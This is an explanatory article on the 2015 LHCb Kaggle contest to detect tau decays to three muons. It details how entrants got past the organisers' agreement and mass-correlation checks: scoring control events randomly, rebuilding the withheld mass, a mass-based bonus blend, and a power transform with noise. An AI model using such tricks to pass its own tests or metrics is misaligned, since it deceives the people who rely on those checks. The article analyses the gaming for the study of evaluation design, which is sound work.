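# Flavours of Physics: the 2015 LHCb Kaggle contest and its tests against simulation artefacts

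## The decay, the data and the score

Flavours of Physics was a three-month machine-learning contest held in 2015 on Kaggle, a website where organisations post data and anyone can compete for a prize by predicting the answers. Its organisers came from CERN, the universities of Warwick and Zürich, and the Yandex School of Data Analysis in Moscow. The data came from LHCb, one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Entrants had to build a classifier, a program that scores each collision event. The score should be high if a tau lepton (a heavy relative of the electron) decayed into three muons in that event (signal), and low if the event only looks that way (background).

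No one has ever observed this decay, so the organisers had to simulate the signal, while the background came from real data. A classifier could therefore do well by learning to distinguish simulated events from real ones, which is of no use to physicists. To prevent this, the organisers required entries to pass two extra tests before they were scored, but entrants found ways round both.

### Why physicists look for the decay

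The electron, muon and tau are the three flavours of charged lepton, and each has a matching neutrino. Ordinary decays conserve flavour. When a tau decays into a muon, it also produces a tau neutrino, which carries the tau flavour, and a muon antineutrino, which cancels the muon's flavour. A tau decay into three muons and nothing else, written τ → μμμ, would not conserve flavour.

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their forces, forbids this decay if neutrinos have no mass. Neutrinos do have mass, as physicists learned from neutrinos that change flavour in flight, so the decay is possible but extremely rare. The LHCb collaboration's *Search for the lepton flavour violating decay τ−→μ−μ+μ−* (2015) puts the branching fraction (the share of taus that would decay this way) at 10⁻⁴⁰ or smaller, and its successor, *Search for τ−→μ−μ+μ− decays at the LHCb experiment with Run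 2 data* (2026), puts it around 10⁻⁵⁵. No conceivable experiment could detect a decay at either rate, so a confirmed sighting would mean new physics. Some proposed extensions of the Standard Model, including theories with an extra force-carrying particle, predict rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸.

The larger rates are worth searching for because they would produce many decays in LHCb's data. LHCb took a third of its early data at the lower beam energy. Based on its estimate of how often its collisions make taus, that third should have contained about 85 billion of them. At a branching fraction of 10⁻⁸, about 850 would have decayed into three muons, though the detector would have missed many. LHCb found no excess over background in the full sample. In 2015 it set an upper limit on the branching fraction of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ at 90% confidence, or about one tau in 22 million.

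The Belle experiment in Japan had already set a limit of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, which was a motive for the contest. In a February 2015 planning talk, *Kaggle challenge from LHCb*, Bettler, Chrząszcz and colleagues (2015) estimated that the next batch of data would lower LHCb's expected limit from 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, still weaker than Belle's. Better classifiers might close the gap. Searches since then have not found the decay. LHCb's 2026 limit is 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, level with that of Belle's successor, and *Review of flavour physics at ATLAS and CMS* (2026) reports no significant excess at the collider's two largest experiments.

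### Simulated signal and real background

Nobody has a real example of τ → μμμ, so anyone training a classifier on it must simulate some. A program generates proton collisions in which a tau decays into three muons, then models how the detector would respond to the particles. The modelling is good but imperfect, so simulated events have some features that real events lack, called simulation artefacts.

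The detector records plenty of background. Some of it comes from three unrelated tracks that happen to cross near one point, and some from heavier particles that decay into pions and kaons, which are misidentified as muons. To collect background without signal, physicists use the reconstructed mass, which they compute from the momenta of the three supposed muons. A genuine decay would give a value close to the tau's mass, about 1,777 MeV/c², whereas most background spreads smoothly over a wide range. In its 2015 search, LHCb kept events between 1,600 and 1,950 MeV/c² and treated the window within 20 MeV/c² of the tau's mass as the region where signal might appear. The ranges on either side of that window are the sidebands. Events there are almost certainly background, and they resemble the background inside the window.

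In the training data, every signal event is simulated and every background event is real, so a flaw in the simulation can help distinguish the two classes. If the simulation makes the fitted tracks of muons slightly too clean, for example, track quality will separate the classes even if it is unrelated to whether a real event contains a tau decay. A classifier will use this difference, and its score will rise. That gain disappears on new detector data, where all events are real. The classifier may even reject true tau decays because their tracks are less clean than the simulated ones.

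This is a case of **shortcut learning**, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but not in the intended use. It can happen without anyone intending it. In **leaderboard gaming**, contestants deliberately raise their score by means that do not improve performance on the task the score is meant to measure. The two can occur together, as when an entrant notices that a classifier relies on simulation artefacts and helps it to do so undetected.

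Bettler and colleagues counted the mixture of simulated and real events among the things that made their contest more realistic than its predecessor. Yet LHCb's own 2015 analysis had trained its main classifier on simulated signal and simulated background, then calibrated it against real data. With that method, artefacts appear in both signal and background, so they do little to help the classifier separate the two, but it learns only about the kinds of background that somebody thought to simulate. By 2026 the collaboration had switched to simulated signal and real sidebands, the same mixture as in the contest, so the entrants had faced a real difficulty that the physicists would soon share.

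### The Higgs contest of 2014

The contest's predecessor was the 2014 Higgs Boson Machine Learning challenge, which used events from ATLAS, another experiment at the same collider, and drew close to 2,000 participants on Kaggle. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) describes both contests from the organisers' side. Entrants in the 2014 challenge had to separate Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of taus from other processes. All the events were simulated, so any errors in the simulation affected both signal and background.

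The gaming that occurred was of the usual kind for a Kaggle contest. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, the public leaderboard, during the contest, but the final ranking depends on another part that stays hidden. An entrant who submits often can tune a model to the quirks of the public part. The team that led the public leaderboard in 2014 said it had done this, adjusting its parameters semi-automatically, and it fell to eighth place when the hidden scores came out.

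The hidden part of the data worked as a safeguard there, but it could not have protected against simulation artefacts in 2015. The signal in the contest's test data was also simulated, in both the hidden and public parts, so a classifier that had learned to spot simulation would do equally well on both.

The Higgs data contained one shortcut. Each event carried a weight, used to calculate how many such events to expect in reality, and the weight almost revealed whether the event was signal. The organisers foresaw the problem and left the weights out of the test data. After the contest they released all the data with a warning, but some later users trained on the weights anyway and reported excellent results. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin suggest that the column's name should have included a warning not to train on it.

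### The files and the features

The 2015 contest needed more files than usual because of the two extra tests. The agreement test was meant to reject classifiers that score simulated and real events differently. The organisers ran it on a control channel, the well-known decay Ds → φπ with φ → μμ, which resembles the signal and for which they had both simulated and real examples. The mass-correlation test was meant to reject classifiers whose scores depend on the reconstructed mass, since these can produce a false peak from background alone.

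| File | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| training.csv | Labelled signal and background | Training the classifier |
| check_agreement.csv | Control-channel events, labelled as simulated or real | Trying the agreement test at home |
| check_correlation.csv | Events with the same features as the training data | Trying the mass-correlation test at home |
| test.csv | Unlabelled mixture of simulated signal, real background, and simulated and real control events | Producing the scores to submit |

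The organisers' accounts conflict on whether the training background included simulated events. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin's list of the files says the background came from sidebands "and from the simulation", but elsewhere in the same chapter they describe it as real sideband data only. The organisers' slides, *"Flavours of Physics" challenge* by Likhomanneko, Chrząszcz and colleagues, also describe it that way, as does *Lepton Flavour Violation Identification in Tau Decay (τ−→µ−µ−µ+) Using Artificial Intelligence* by Mesuga (2022), a later user of the files. The mention of simulation is most likely a mistake, because the artefacts would have been a weaker cue than they proved to be if some of the background had been simulated.

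Each event came with several dozen measured features. *Flavours of Physics* (Wójcik, 2015), a talk by the entrant who finished fourth, lists and explains them; 46 remain after excluding those that were withheld. Many describe the geometry of the decay: how far the tau candidate flew from the collision point, how long it lived, how well the three tracks meet at a single point, and whether the candidate's momentum points back to its expected origin. Others give the momentum and direction of each muon. A large group measures isolation, which is how little other activity there was near the tracks. Tracks from a genuine tau decay should be somewhat isolated, while tracks that cross by chance tend to have other particles nearby.

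The organisers included three further features in the training data but withheld them from the test data:

- **mass**, the reconstructed mass. All the background came from the sidebands and the signal clusters at the tau's mass, so with this column a classifier would have had hardly anything left to learn.
- **production**, a code for the process that made the tau. The simulation records this for every simulated event, whereas real events carry the filler value −99. It is the purest shortcut in the data: one look at the column separates simulated from real.
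- **min_ANNmuon**, a measure of how muon-like the least convincing of the three tracks is, which comes from neural networks that LHCb trains to identify particles. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin name it as an example of a feature that the simulation models imperfectly.

The organisers still used min_ANNmuon themselves. They computed the score only on events above a threshold value, which removed those where a track was probably not a muon. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin give the threshold as 0.04, but it is 0.4 in the starter kit, the example code that the organisers gave to entrants. Since the starter kit was the working code, the later figure of 0.04 looks like a misplaced decimal point.

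### The weighted AUC

To use a classifier, a physicist picks a threshold and keeps the events that score above it. The share of signal events kept is the true positive rate, and the share of background events kept is the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random signal event outscores a random background event. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

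The contest used a weighted version. The starter kit cuts the plot into five horizontal strips, at true positive rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and weights the area under the curve in each strip in the proportions 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the bottom up. In symbols, with t for the true positive rate and FPR(t) for the false positive rate at which the curve reaches it,

score = ∫ w(t) · (1 − FPR(t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

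where w(t) is 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 in the successive strips, so that a perfect classifier again scores 1. Two consequences are easy to miss. Random guessing earns 0.7 on this scale, and a perfect score requires only that four fifths of the signal events outrank all of the background. The last fifth does not count.

The bottom strips have the most weight because they correspond to strict thresholds, which let little background through. A search succeeds when the number of selected events clearly exceeds the background that physicists expect. If they expect 10,000 background events, chance alone will move the count by about 100 either way, so ten true decays would go unnoticed. The same ten decays would stand out if physicists expected only one background event. According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, most of the sensitivity comes from the region where the expected background is about one event.

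LHCb's real analysis set limits with a statistical procedure called the CLs method, which takes too much computation to run on thousands of contest entries. The contest used the weighted AUC instead, though physicists have disputed whether any AUC is a good substitute. Valassi (2018), in *ROC curves, AUC's and alternatives in HEP event selection*, argued that the AUC is irrelevant to choosing events for an analysis, partly because when two ROC curves cross, the classifier with the larger area may give the less precise measurement. Which classifier is better depends on how much signal and background there is, which the curve doesn't show. The contest's weights partly address this objection by favouring the region that matters to a search, but they are fixed in advance and don't account for the actual number of background events.

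### Entrants and prizes

The contest ran from July to October 2015 with money from the Yandex Data Factory, Intel and the University of Zürich, according to CERN Courier's *LHCb awards physics prizes for its Kaggle competition* (2016). Likhomanenko and colleagues counted 673 teams and 10,124 entries. The first three places shared $15,000, and a separate physics prize went to the entries that LHCb's physicists judged most useful to the experiment.

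The leading entrants presented their solutions that December at a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference in Montreal, whose programme, *Applying (machine) Learning to Experimental Physics* (2015), names them. Alexander Guschin and Vlad Mironov came first, Alexander Gramolin of the Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk came second, and Josef Slavicek came third. Michał Wójcik, of the software company Avast, came fourth, one place below the prizes.

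## The agreement test and how it was evaded

The agreement test compares a classifier's scores on simulated and real events from the control channel, Ds → φπ.

### The control channel

The Ds particle contains a charm and a strange quark. It decays into a pion and a φ meson, and the φ immediately decays into two muons. This leaves three charged tracks that meet a short distance from the collision point, as in the signal, but one of the tracks is a pion. The parent particle is also heavier, at about 1,968 MeV/c² compared with 1,777 for the tau.

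LHCb had already relied on this decay in its own analysis. In *Search for the lepton flavour violating decay τ−→μ−μ+μ−*, the collaboration ran its main classifier on simulated and real control events and found that the scores agreed well. It used the control events to correct the simulated scores and allowed an uncertainty of 2% for any remaining differences. The contest turned this comparison into a pass-or-fail test for entries.

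The official test ran on the unlabelled control events in the test data, so entrants had to submit scores for them without being told which events they were.

### The KS distance

The test measures disagreement by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. For any score s, let F_simulation(s) be the share of simulated control events that score below s, and F_real(s) the same share for real control events. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two at any value of s:

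KS = max |F_simulation − F_real|

An entry passed if the KS distance between its scores for simulated and real control events was below 0.09. Suppose 40% of the simulated events score below 0.5, against 52% of the real ones. The gap at that point is 0.12. The KS distance is the largest gap at any score, so it is at least 0.12 and the entry fails.

The test did catch classifiers that were not built to evade it. Vicens Gaitan, one of the entrants, trained a classifier on all the available features, including the badly simulated ones, plus the tau's reconstructed mass (*Data Doping*, 2016). It had an almost perfect weighted AUC of 0.99999, but its KS distance was 0.2226, about two and a half times the limit.

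The test was more lenient at strict thresholds, which matter most to a search, because it limited the absolute difference between the fractions of simulated and real events scoring above a threshold. If 8% of simulated control events and 2% of real ones score above a high threshold, the difference is only 0.06, so the entry can pass even though its classifier is four times as likely to keep a simulated decay as a real one.

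### The reasoning behind the test

A pass was supposed to show that a classifier did not rely on simulation artefacts. That inference has two premises:

1. Simulated control events contain the same artefacts as simulated signal events.
2. A classifier that uses artefacts to pick out signal also uses them when it scores control events.

If both hold, a classifier that relies on artefacts will score simulated control events differently from real ones and fail the test. A classifier that passes therefore relies on artefacts little or not at all.

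Gaitan openly stated the premise about shared artefacts as a hypothesis. LHCb's calibration depends on a similar assumption. Chrząszcz (2015) explained to a Kaggle seminar, in *τ → µµµ in LHCb*, that the physicists assume the signal and the control channel differ only in their kinematics, such as masses and decay times, and find this to be correct in the simulation. The premise is plausible, since the same program models the same detector for both channels. It cannot be exactly right, because the control channel has a pion where the signal has a third muon. An error in how the simulation treats that muon might not show up in control events.

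Entrants exploited the premise about how classifiers behave, which holds if a classifier cannot tell control events from the rest. But a classifier can be any function of the features, so it can apply different rules to different events. If it can recognise control events, it can ignore artefacts in them and use artefacts everywhere else. The agreement test then measures only the rule for control events, which does not affect how the classifier finds signal.

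Gilles Louppe of New York University and Tim Head of EPFL in Lausanne described this loophole. According to *Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications* (Louppe and Head, 2016), whenever control data can be told apart from training data, there are classifiers that exploit artefacts and still pass. Another version of their slides, *Classification with a control channel*, adds the condition that the features separate the classes better in simulation than in reality, and concludes that a pass "does not tell you anything" about the classifier. The more careful wording in the 2016 version is that a pass should not be taken to mean that the classifier is free of artefacts. That wording is better, because a pass is still some evidence when the classifier had no means of recognising control events and nobody selected it for passing.

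### Louppe and Head's toy example

Louppe and Head made up a small classification problem to show that this can happen without any intent to cheat. As in the contest, the training data were simulated signal and real background, and there were simulated and real control events for the test. Because the data were artificial, Louppe and Head could also generate real signal events, which no physicist has, and measure how well a classifier would perform on real data.

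Each event has three features:

- **X1** is the artefact. It differs between simulated and real events, but among real events it is no help in separating signal from background.
- **X2** is the legitimate cue, which differs between signal and background.
- **X3** differs between the training events and the control events. It has no other power to separate signal from background.

Louppe and Head then trained 2,000 small decision trees. A decision tree sorts events using yes-or-no questions about whether a feature is above a certain value. Each tree had at most five end points, and so at most four questions, and the training program picked the feature for each question at random. For every tree, they computed the unweighted AUC on simulated signal and real background, and the KS distance on the control events. Of the trees with a KS distance below 0.09, they kept the one with the highest AUC.

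| Measurement on the selected tree | Value |
|---|---|
| AUC, simulated signal against real background | 0.9863 |
| KS distance on control events | 0.0578 |
| AUC, real signal against real background | 0.9097 |

Only the bottom row shows the performance a physicist would get on real data, and nobody could compute it in a real search. The tree appears to rank 1.4% of random pairs of one signal and one background event in the wrong order, but on real data it gets 9% wrong, more than six times as many.

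The selected tree uses X1 to separate the classes, and it passes the agreement test because it also uses X3. A tree can do this by splitting on X3 early, which sends most control events down one branch and most training events down the other. It then splits on X1 only in the training branch, so simulated and real events in the control branch get similar scores.

Louppe and Head trained each of the 2,000 trees in the ordinary way, with random choices, and built none of them to evade the test. From the trees that passed, they selected the one with the highest AUC, which used the artefact where this raised the AUC but not where the test would detect it. The contest ran the same kind of selection on a larger scale, with entrants who did not choose at random.

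The difference between 0.9863 and 0.9097 shows how misleading the apparent score was. Measuring how much the shortcut hurt performance would instead require a comparison with the best tree that ignores X1. Using only three features also makes the problem look easier to spot than it was in the contest. Louppe and Head pointed out that the contest's artefacts could be spread over several features, so that plotting the features one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, but a learning algorithm could still find the pattern.

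### The recipe for the contest

What the trees did by chance, an entrant could do on purpose. Louppe and Head gave a recipe for winning:

1. Learn to distinguish training events from control events.
2. Train a classifier for signal and background on the training data, with full freedom to exploit simulation artefacts.
3. Give random scores to the events that look like control events, and use the classifier's scores for all the others.

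Random scores have the same distribution for simulated and real events, so the KS distance on control events drops to nearly zero. The weighted AUC does not fall, because the organisers computed it only on signal and background events.

The first step was to tell control events from signal events, and the organisers had supplied everything needed to do it. Likhomanenko and colleagues later acknowledged that the two kinds of event behave quite differently, and that the file for trying the agreement test at home contained plenty of control events to train on. The reconstructed mass separates them especially well. In LHCb's 2015 analysis, the mass range for tau candidates ended at 1,950 MeV/c², while the control events lay within 20 MeV/c² of the Ds mass, so the two ranges barely overlapped. The test data lacked the mass, but entrants could compute it from other features.

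The first step does not have to work well. Suppose it misses the same fraction m of control events in the simulated and real data, and the missed events are typical of the rest. The randomly scored events add nothing to the gap between the two distributions, so the KS distance is m times what the classifier would have had without the recipe. Gaitan's unrestricted classifier, which had a distance of 0.2226, could then pass even if the first step missed 40% of the control events.

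Louppe and Head submitted a solution of this kind out of competition. According to Likhomanenko and colleagues, it held first place for about a month of the three-month contest. Entrants could also pass the agreement test with a power transform of the scores, which they used against the mass-correlation test. The transform cut the KS distance of Gaitan's classifier from 0.2226 to 0.0088.

### The cost to the physics

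The agreement test stood in for a step that LHCb cannot leave out. To turn a count of candidate decays into a branching fraction, or into a limit on one, physicists need to know how many taus there were and what share of the three-muon decays their selection would keep. They get both from the control channel. Chrząszcz gave the formula in his talk, on 21 August 2015, while the contest was running:

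B(τ → μμμ) = α × N_sig

α = [B(Ds → φπ) / B(Ds → τν)] × f × (ε_norm / ε_sig) × (1 / N_norm)

N_sig and N_norm are the numbers of signal and control decays observed. The efficiencies ε_sig and ε_norm are the shares of signal and control decays that survive the selection. Each B is a branching fraction, and those of the two Ds decays are known from other measurements. The factor f is the share of taus that come from Ds decays, about four fifths. The multiplier α is the branching fraction that a single observed signal decay would imply, so a smaller α means a more sensitive search.

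The signal efficiency is the difficult term, because physicists cannot measure it on real signal. They take it from the simulation and correct it by the ratio found in the control channel:

ε_sig = ε_sig(simulated) × ε_norm(real) / ε_norm(simulated)

For example, if the selection keeps 45% of simulated control decays but 30% of real ones, the ratio is two thirds. A simulated signal efficiency of 60% then becomes 40%.

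Chrząszcz used the formula to explain why the evasion mattered. A classifier that scores control events at random rejects many of them. In his account, the signal efficiency is still correct, but N_norm shrinks, so α grows and the search becomes less sensitive.

The selection does discard control events, but this is probably the lesser harm. It lowers ε_norm and N_norm in the same proportion, so the two largely cancel in α. The statistical uncertainty still grows, because the physicists have fewer control decays to count.

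The greater harm is to the estimate of signal efficiency, which is correct only if the classifier doesn't use artefacts, and the recipe exists to let it use them. Suppose again that a classifier keeps 60% of simulated signal but would keep only 40% of real signal. If it scores control events at random, it keeps the same share of simulated and real ones. The ratio of the two shares is then 1, so the correction changes nothing and the physicists still believe the efficiency is 60%. Their upper limit on the branching fraction comes out a third too low, and they would claim to have ruled out rates that their data still allow.

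LHCb's later practice avoids losing control events but is still open to this error. In *Search for τ−→μ−μ+μ− decays at the LHCb experiment with Run 2 data*, the control events were already clean enough that the collaboration did not apply its classifiers' thresholds to them. It still compared the classifiers' scores on simulated and real control events, found small disagreements, and used the ratios to correct the simulation. A classifier that recognised control events and scored them at random would show no disagreement between simulated and real events.

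### The organisers' response

Likhomanenko and colleagues listed three ways of handling what they called the leak: ignore it; stop the contest, repair the metric and the data, and start again; or leave the rules alone and tell the entrants what the consequences might be.

They chose to inform the entrants in two posts on the contest's forum, one a reminder about the training data and the other an explanation of how physicists use machine learning. A restart would have required a better rule, and they found it difficult to specify with mathematical precision what such a rule should check. They wanted a classifier that would not introduce new errors later in the analysis, and physicists normally judge that by experience.

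The posts did not change anyone's score. Entrants who followed the advice gave up places on the leaderboard, which still decided the main prizes. The organisers had expected this kind of problem. According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, they created the separate physics prize mainly because such an unusual set-up could tempt entrants to bypass the checks with solutions that were meaningless to physicists.

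For future contests, Likhomanenko and colleagues suggested also comparing a classifier's scores on simulated signal and simulated control events. Both sets come from the simulation, so shared artefacts cannot cause a difference between them. A large difference would suggest that the classifier treats control events as a separate class. This comparison would detect the recipe above. If 90% of simulated signal events score above 0.5 and control events get uniformly random scores, half of the control events score above 0.5, and the two fractions differ by 0.4.

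The limit for this comparison would be hard to set. Even a classifier that does not exploit simulation artefacts will score the two decays somewhat differently, since they differ in mass, lifetime and one of the three particles produced, so too strict a limit would reject good classifiers.

A small change to the recipe would also defeat the new test. Instead of uniformly random scores, the entrant could give each suspected control event a score drawn at random from those that the classifier gives to simulated signal. Simulated control events, real control events and simulated signal would then all have nearly the same distribution of scores, and the entry would pass both the original test and the new one. Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledged that it is "in general difficult to make it hack-proof". Gaitan's data doping and the density-ratio reweighting that Louppe and Head recommended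 both change the training instead, so that exploiting artefacts helps the classifier less.

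## The mass-correlation test and how it was evaded

The mass-correlation test required a classifier's scores to have nearly the same distribution at every reconstructed mass, to prevent false peaks in the mass spectrum.

### How a false peak arises

After selecting events with a classifier, physicists plot the events' reconstructed masses and look for a peak at the tau's mass above the smooth background. To estimate the background under a possible peak, LHCb fits an exponential curve to the events more than 30 MeV/c² away from the tau's mass, as Chrząszcz told the Kaggle seminar, and extends the curve across the gap. This works only if the selection does not favour or disfavour masses in the gap.

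Suppose 7,000 background events are spread evenly between 1,600 and 1,950 MeV/c², so that 800 of them fall within 20 MeV/c² of the tau's mass. If a classifier keeps 1% of the background at every mass, about 8 events remain in that window, which matches the fit's prediction. If it keeps 5% in the window but 1% elsewhere, 40 events remain and the fit still predicts 8. Chance alone would move the count by about 3, so the excess would look like overwhelming evidence for a decay that never happened. If the classifier instead keeps too little background near the tau's mass, the fit predicts too much, and a real signal could go unnoticed.

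Physicists use the mass, but only after the classifier has run. Chrząszcz gave three reasons for keeping it out of the classifier. The control channel lies at a different mass, so physicists could not use it to calibrate a classifier that depends on mass. The simulation gets the mass resolution wrong, so the width of the simulated peak is itself an artefact. And the mass plot is easier to interpret if the classifier has not sorted the events by mass.

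### The CvM distance

The organisers measured dependence on mass with the Cramér-von Mises (CvM) distance, as follows:

1. Sort the events by reconstructed mass and divide them into ranges.
2. For each range, compare the distribution of scores in that range with the distribution over all events.
3. Average the results over the ranges. The entry passes if the average is below 0.002.

The comparison in the second step is

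CvM_range = ∫ (F_all − F_range)² dF_all

where F_all(s) is the share of all events that score below s, and F_range(s) is the same share within the range. The integral averages the squared gap over the scores of all the events. If the gap were 0.04 at every score, the distance would be 0.0016, and at 0.05 it would be 0.0025. The limit therefore allows a typical gap of about four and a half percentage points.

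The events in this test have to be nearly all background. Signal events cluster at the tau's mass, and a good classifier gives them high scores, so every good classifier would fail if the sample contained much signal.

The distance for a single range cannot exceed 1/3, which it approaches when every event in a narrow range outscores all the others. If the score depends only on the mass, the average over many narrow ranges is about 1/6, or 0.167. Even random scores give a distance above zero, because the scores in a small range differ from the overall distribution by chance. For ranges of n events the expected distance is about 1/(6n), which is 0.0008 for 200 events. A classifier whose scores don't depend on mass can therefore reach a good part of the 0.002 limit by chance.

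### Rebuilding the withheld mass

Gaitan published code for two ways of calculating the withheld mass from other features.

The first uses the momenta. Each track has a momentum p_i, a transverse momentum pT_i (the part at right angles to the beam) and a pseudorapidity η_i, which encodes its angle to the beam. With the muon's known mass, m_μ, these give the candidate's energy E and its momentum along the beam, p_z:

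E = Σ √(p_i² + m_μ²)

p_z = Σ pT_i × sinh(η_i)

The data also give the candidate's own transverse momentum, pT. Its total momentum is p = √(pT² + p_z²), and its mass, in units where the speed of light is 1, is

m = √(E² − p²)

The second method uses the lifetime t and the flight distance d:

m = p × t × c / d

where c is the speed of light. Likhomanneko and colleagues summarised this as momentum divided by speed, and remarked that it takes "a bit of physics background but not much". The speed here is the distance flown divided by the lifetime on the particle's own clock. The detector has no such clock. A lifetime normally comes from the distance, the momentum and the mass, so the formula most likely reverses the calculation that produced the lifetime column. In that case the organisers had removed the mass and left in a feature derived from it.

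Entrants had been discussing the reconstruction on the forum since the beginning of September, more than a month before the contest ended. Wójcik credited the idea to Gramolin's posts there. He reported mean errors of 7.0 and 4.0 MeV/c² for his two reconstructions. He then combined the two with other features in a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and cut the mean error to 2.6 MeV/c².

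That was precise enough to exploit a gap in the background data. The background events came from the sidebands, so none had masses close to the tau's, where the simulated signal lay. A classifier could label an event as signal if its mass fell in the gap and as background otherwise. Real background has no such gap, so this rule would accept every background event in the window where physicists look for the decay. The shortcut would have existed even with a perfect simulation.

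Gaitan used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to measure how useful the mass was. For this measurement, he ignored both of the organisers' tests.

| Features given to the boosted trees | Weighted AUC |
|---|---|
| True mass | 1 to within about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Mass from momenta | 0.9975 |
| Mass from lifetime and flight distance | 0.9968 |
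| Both reconstructed masses | 0.9998 |
| Raw variables only | 0.85 |
| Raw variables, after removing correlations | 0.947 |

The raw variables determine the mass, yet the trees scored only 0.85 with them, halfway between random guessing (0.7) and a perfect score (1.0). Gaitan attributes this to the mass being a tiny effect, about one part in 2,500, in highly correlated variables. A tau whose energy is 50 times its mass, so that m² is 1/2,500 of E², has an energy of about 88,850 MeV and a momentum 17.8 lower in the same units. If its mass were 1,800 instead of 1,777 at the same energy, the momentum would be 18.2 lower. To tell these masses apart, a tree that splits on energy and momentum separately would have to resolve less than half a unit in almost 89,000.

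Principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them, raised the weighted AUC to 0.947, still well below the score achieved with a one-line physics formula for the mass. Withholding the mass was therefore a fairly good safeguard when boosted trees were used without that formula, but a poor one against people who knew it.

### Wójcik's blend

A classifier that relied on the reconstructed mass would normally fail the mass-correlation test. Wójcik's fourth-place entry used the mass, but little enough to stay under the test's limit.

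He first built a score without the mass, Y_Φ. Much of it came from boosted trees with only one question each. A sum of such trees adds up separate contributions from single features, so it cannot represent a quantity like the mass, which depends on several features jointly. He then computed a second score, Y_M, from the reconstructed mass m alone:

Y_M = exp(ln(0.5) × (m − 1776.82)² / 11.0²)

This is a bell curve that equals 1 at the tau's mass, one half at 11 MeV/c² on either side, and less than 0.01 at 30. The final score was

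Y = 0.915 × Y_Φ + 0.085 × Y_M

An event at the tau's mass gets a bonus of 0.085, and an event far from it gets none. To reach a final score of 0.88, an event at the tau's mass needs a mass-free score of 0.87, while one in the sidebands needs 0.96.

| Score | Weighted AUC | CvM distance | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_Φ, without the mass | 0.980447 | 0.0011 | 0.058 |
| Y, the blend | 0.999831 | 0.00194 | 0.058 |

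The small bonus closed more than 99% of the gap to a perfect score. Nearly all the signal events received it and hardly any background events did, so a signal event could rank above any background event whose mass-free score was up to 0.09 higher. The KS distance did not change because the blend left the control events in the same order. Their masses lie about 190 MeV/c² above the tau's, where the bell curve is effectively zero.

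The CvM distance stayed just under the limit of 0.002 because the organisers averaged it over all the mass ranges. The bell curve is above half its height for 22 MeV/c², about 6% of the range that LHCb used. If the entire 0.00084 rise in the average came from that 6%, the distance there rose by about 0.013, more than six times the limit, and averaging in the other 94% diluted the increase.

Likhomanenko and colleagues describe a cruder version of the same trick. Entrants added a yes-or-no feature for whether the mass was within some distance Δ of the tau's mass, then tuned Δ.

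### The power transform

Gaitan showed that an entrant could pass without holding back at all. His "recipe to win the challenge", which he presented with a wink, started from the unrestricted classifier, reconstructed mass included, that had failed the agreement test. Its CvM distance was 0.0848, more than 40 times the limit and about half of what a score based purely on mass would get. (One of his plots is labelled 0.85, which is above the possible maximum and must be a misplaced decimal point.)

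He then replaced each score p with

p′ = 0.99 × p⁵⁰⁰⁰ + 0.01 × noise

where the noise is a random number between 0 and 1. The power separates scores that were almost equal:

| Original score p | 0.99 × p⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| 0.9995 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | about 10⁻²² |

The noise term adds at most 0.01. For events that originally scored 0.99 or less, the new score is pure noise. Events that originally scored above about 0.9991 get more than 0.01 from the first term, so they still rank above all of those.

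| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted AUC | 0.9999920 | 0.9999921 |
| CvM distance | 0.0848 | 0.0014 |
| KS distance | 0.2226 | 0.0088 |

The CvM distance fell sharply because few background events scored above 0.9991 and the rest had random scores, which are unrelated to mass. The control events, whose original scores were well below 1, also received random scores.

The weighted AUC stayed high because it gives no weight to the lowest-scoring fifth of the signal events. These can be lost in the noise without penalty, provided that the others still score above the background. Gaitan called the result "useless for physics" because the classifier was just exploiting the gap in the background.

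The trick would fail without the noise, because raising every score to the same power keeps the events in the same order, and the weighted AUC, the CvM distance and the KS distance depend only on that order. The lower ranks must also be scrambled or filled with scores that pass the tests. Noise does this, and the scores of a second, mass-free classifier would too.

Likhomanneko and colleagues say that the first-place entry, by Guschin and Mironov, and the third-place entry, by Slavicek, used an "exponential trick". They list the addition of noise separately, citing Gaitan, so the winners may have filled the lower ranks without adding noise. It is unclear who published the trick first. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin link it to a public Kaggle script by another entrant, Alexander Rakhlin, but give no date. Gaitan's account appeared on Kaggle's blog on 27 October 2015. Rakhlin and Gaitan both later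 won physics prizes for other work, and Chrząszcz (2015), in *Physics Prize Flavours of Physics Challange*, acknowledged that some approaches on Gaitan's blog were hacks.

According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, the top teams reached the "ideal score of 1.0" by getting round the checks. Wójcik's score of 0.999831 came only fourth. At that level, the ranking depended more on how fully each team evaded the checks than on how well it could recognise a tau decay.

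### The proposed repairs

Likhomanenko and colleagues suggested countering the narrow-window trick either by lowering the limit or by taking the maximum CvM distance over the mass ranges instead of the average.

Lowering the limit would not have helped much. A limit of 0.0015 would have rejected Wójcik's blend (0.00194) but passed Gaitan's transformed classifier (0.0014), which depended far more on mass. The limit could not have gone much lower, because even Wójcik's mass-free score had a value of 0.0011.

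Taking the maximum distance across the mass ranges would guard better against the blend. If the bonus raised the distance near the tau's mass by 0.013, as estimated above, low distances in other ranges could not offset it. But the limit would have to be higher than 0.002. With ranges of 200 events, random scores would exceed 0.002 in more than one range in twenty, so even a classifier whose scores were unrelated to mass would fail in at least one range. The sample would also need background events close to the tau's mass, which sidebands do not contain.

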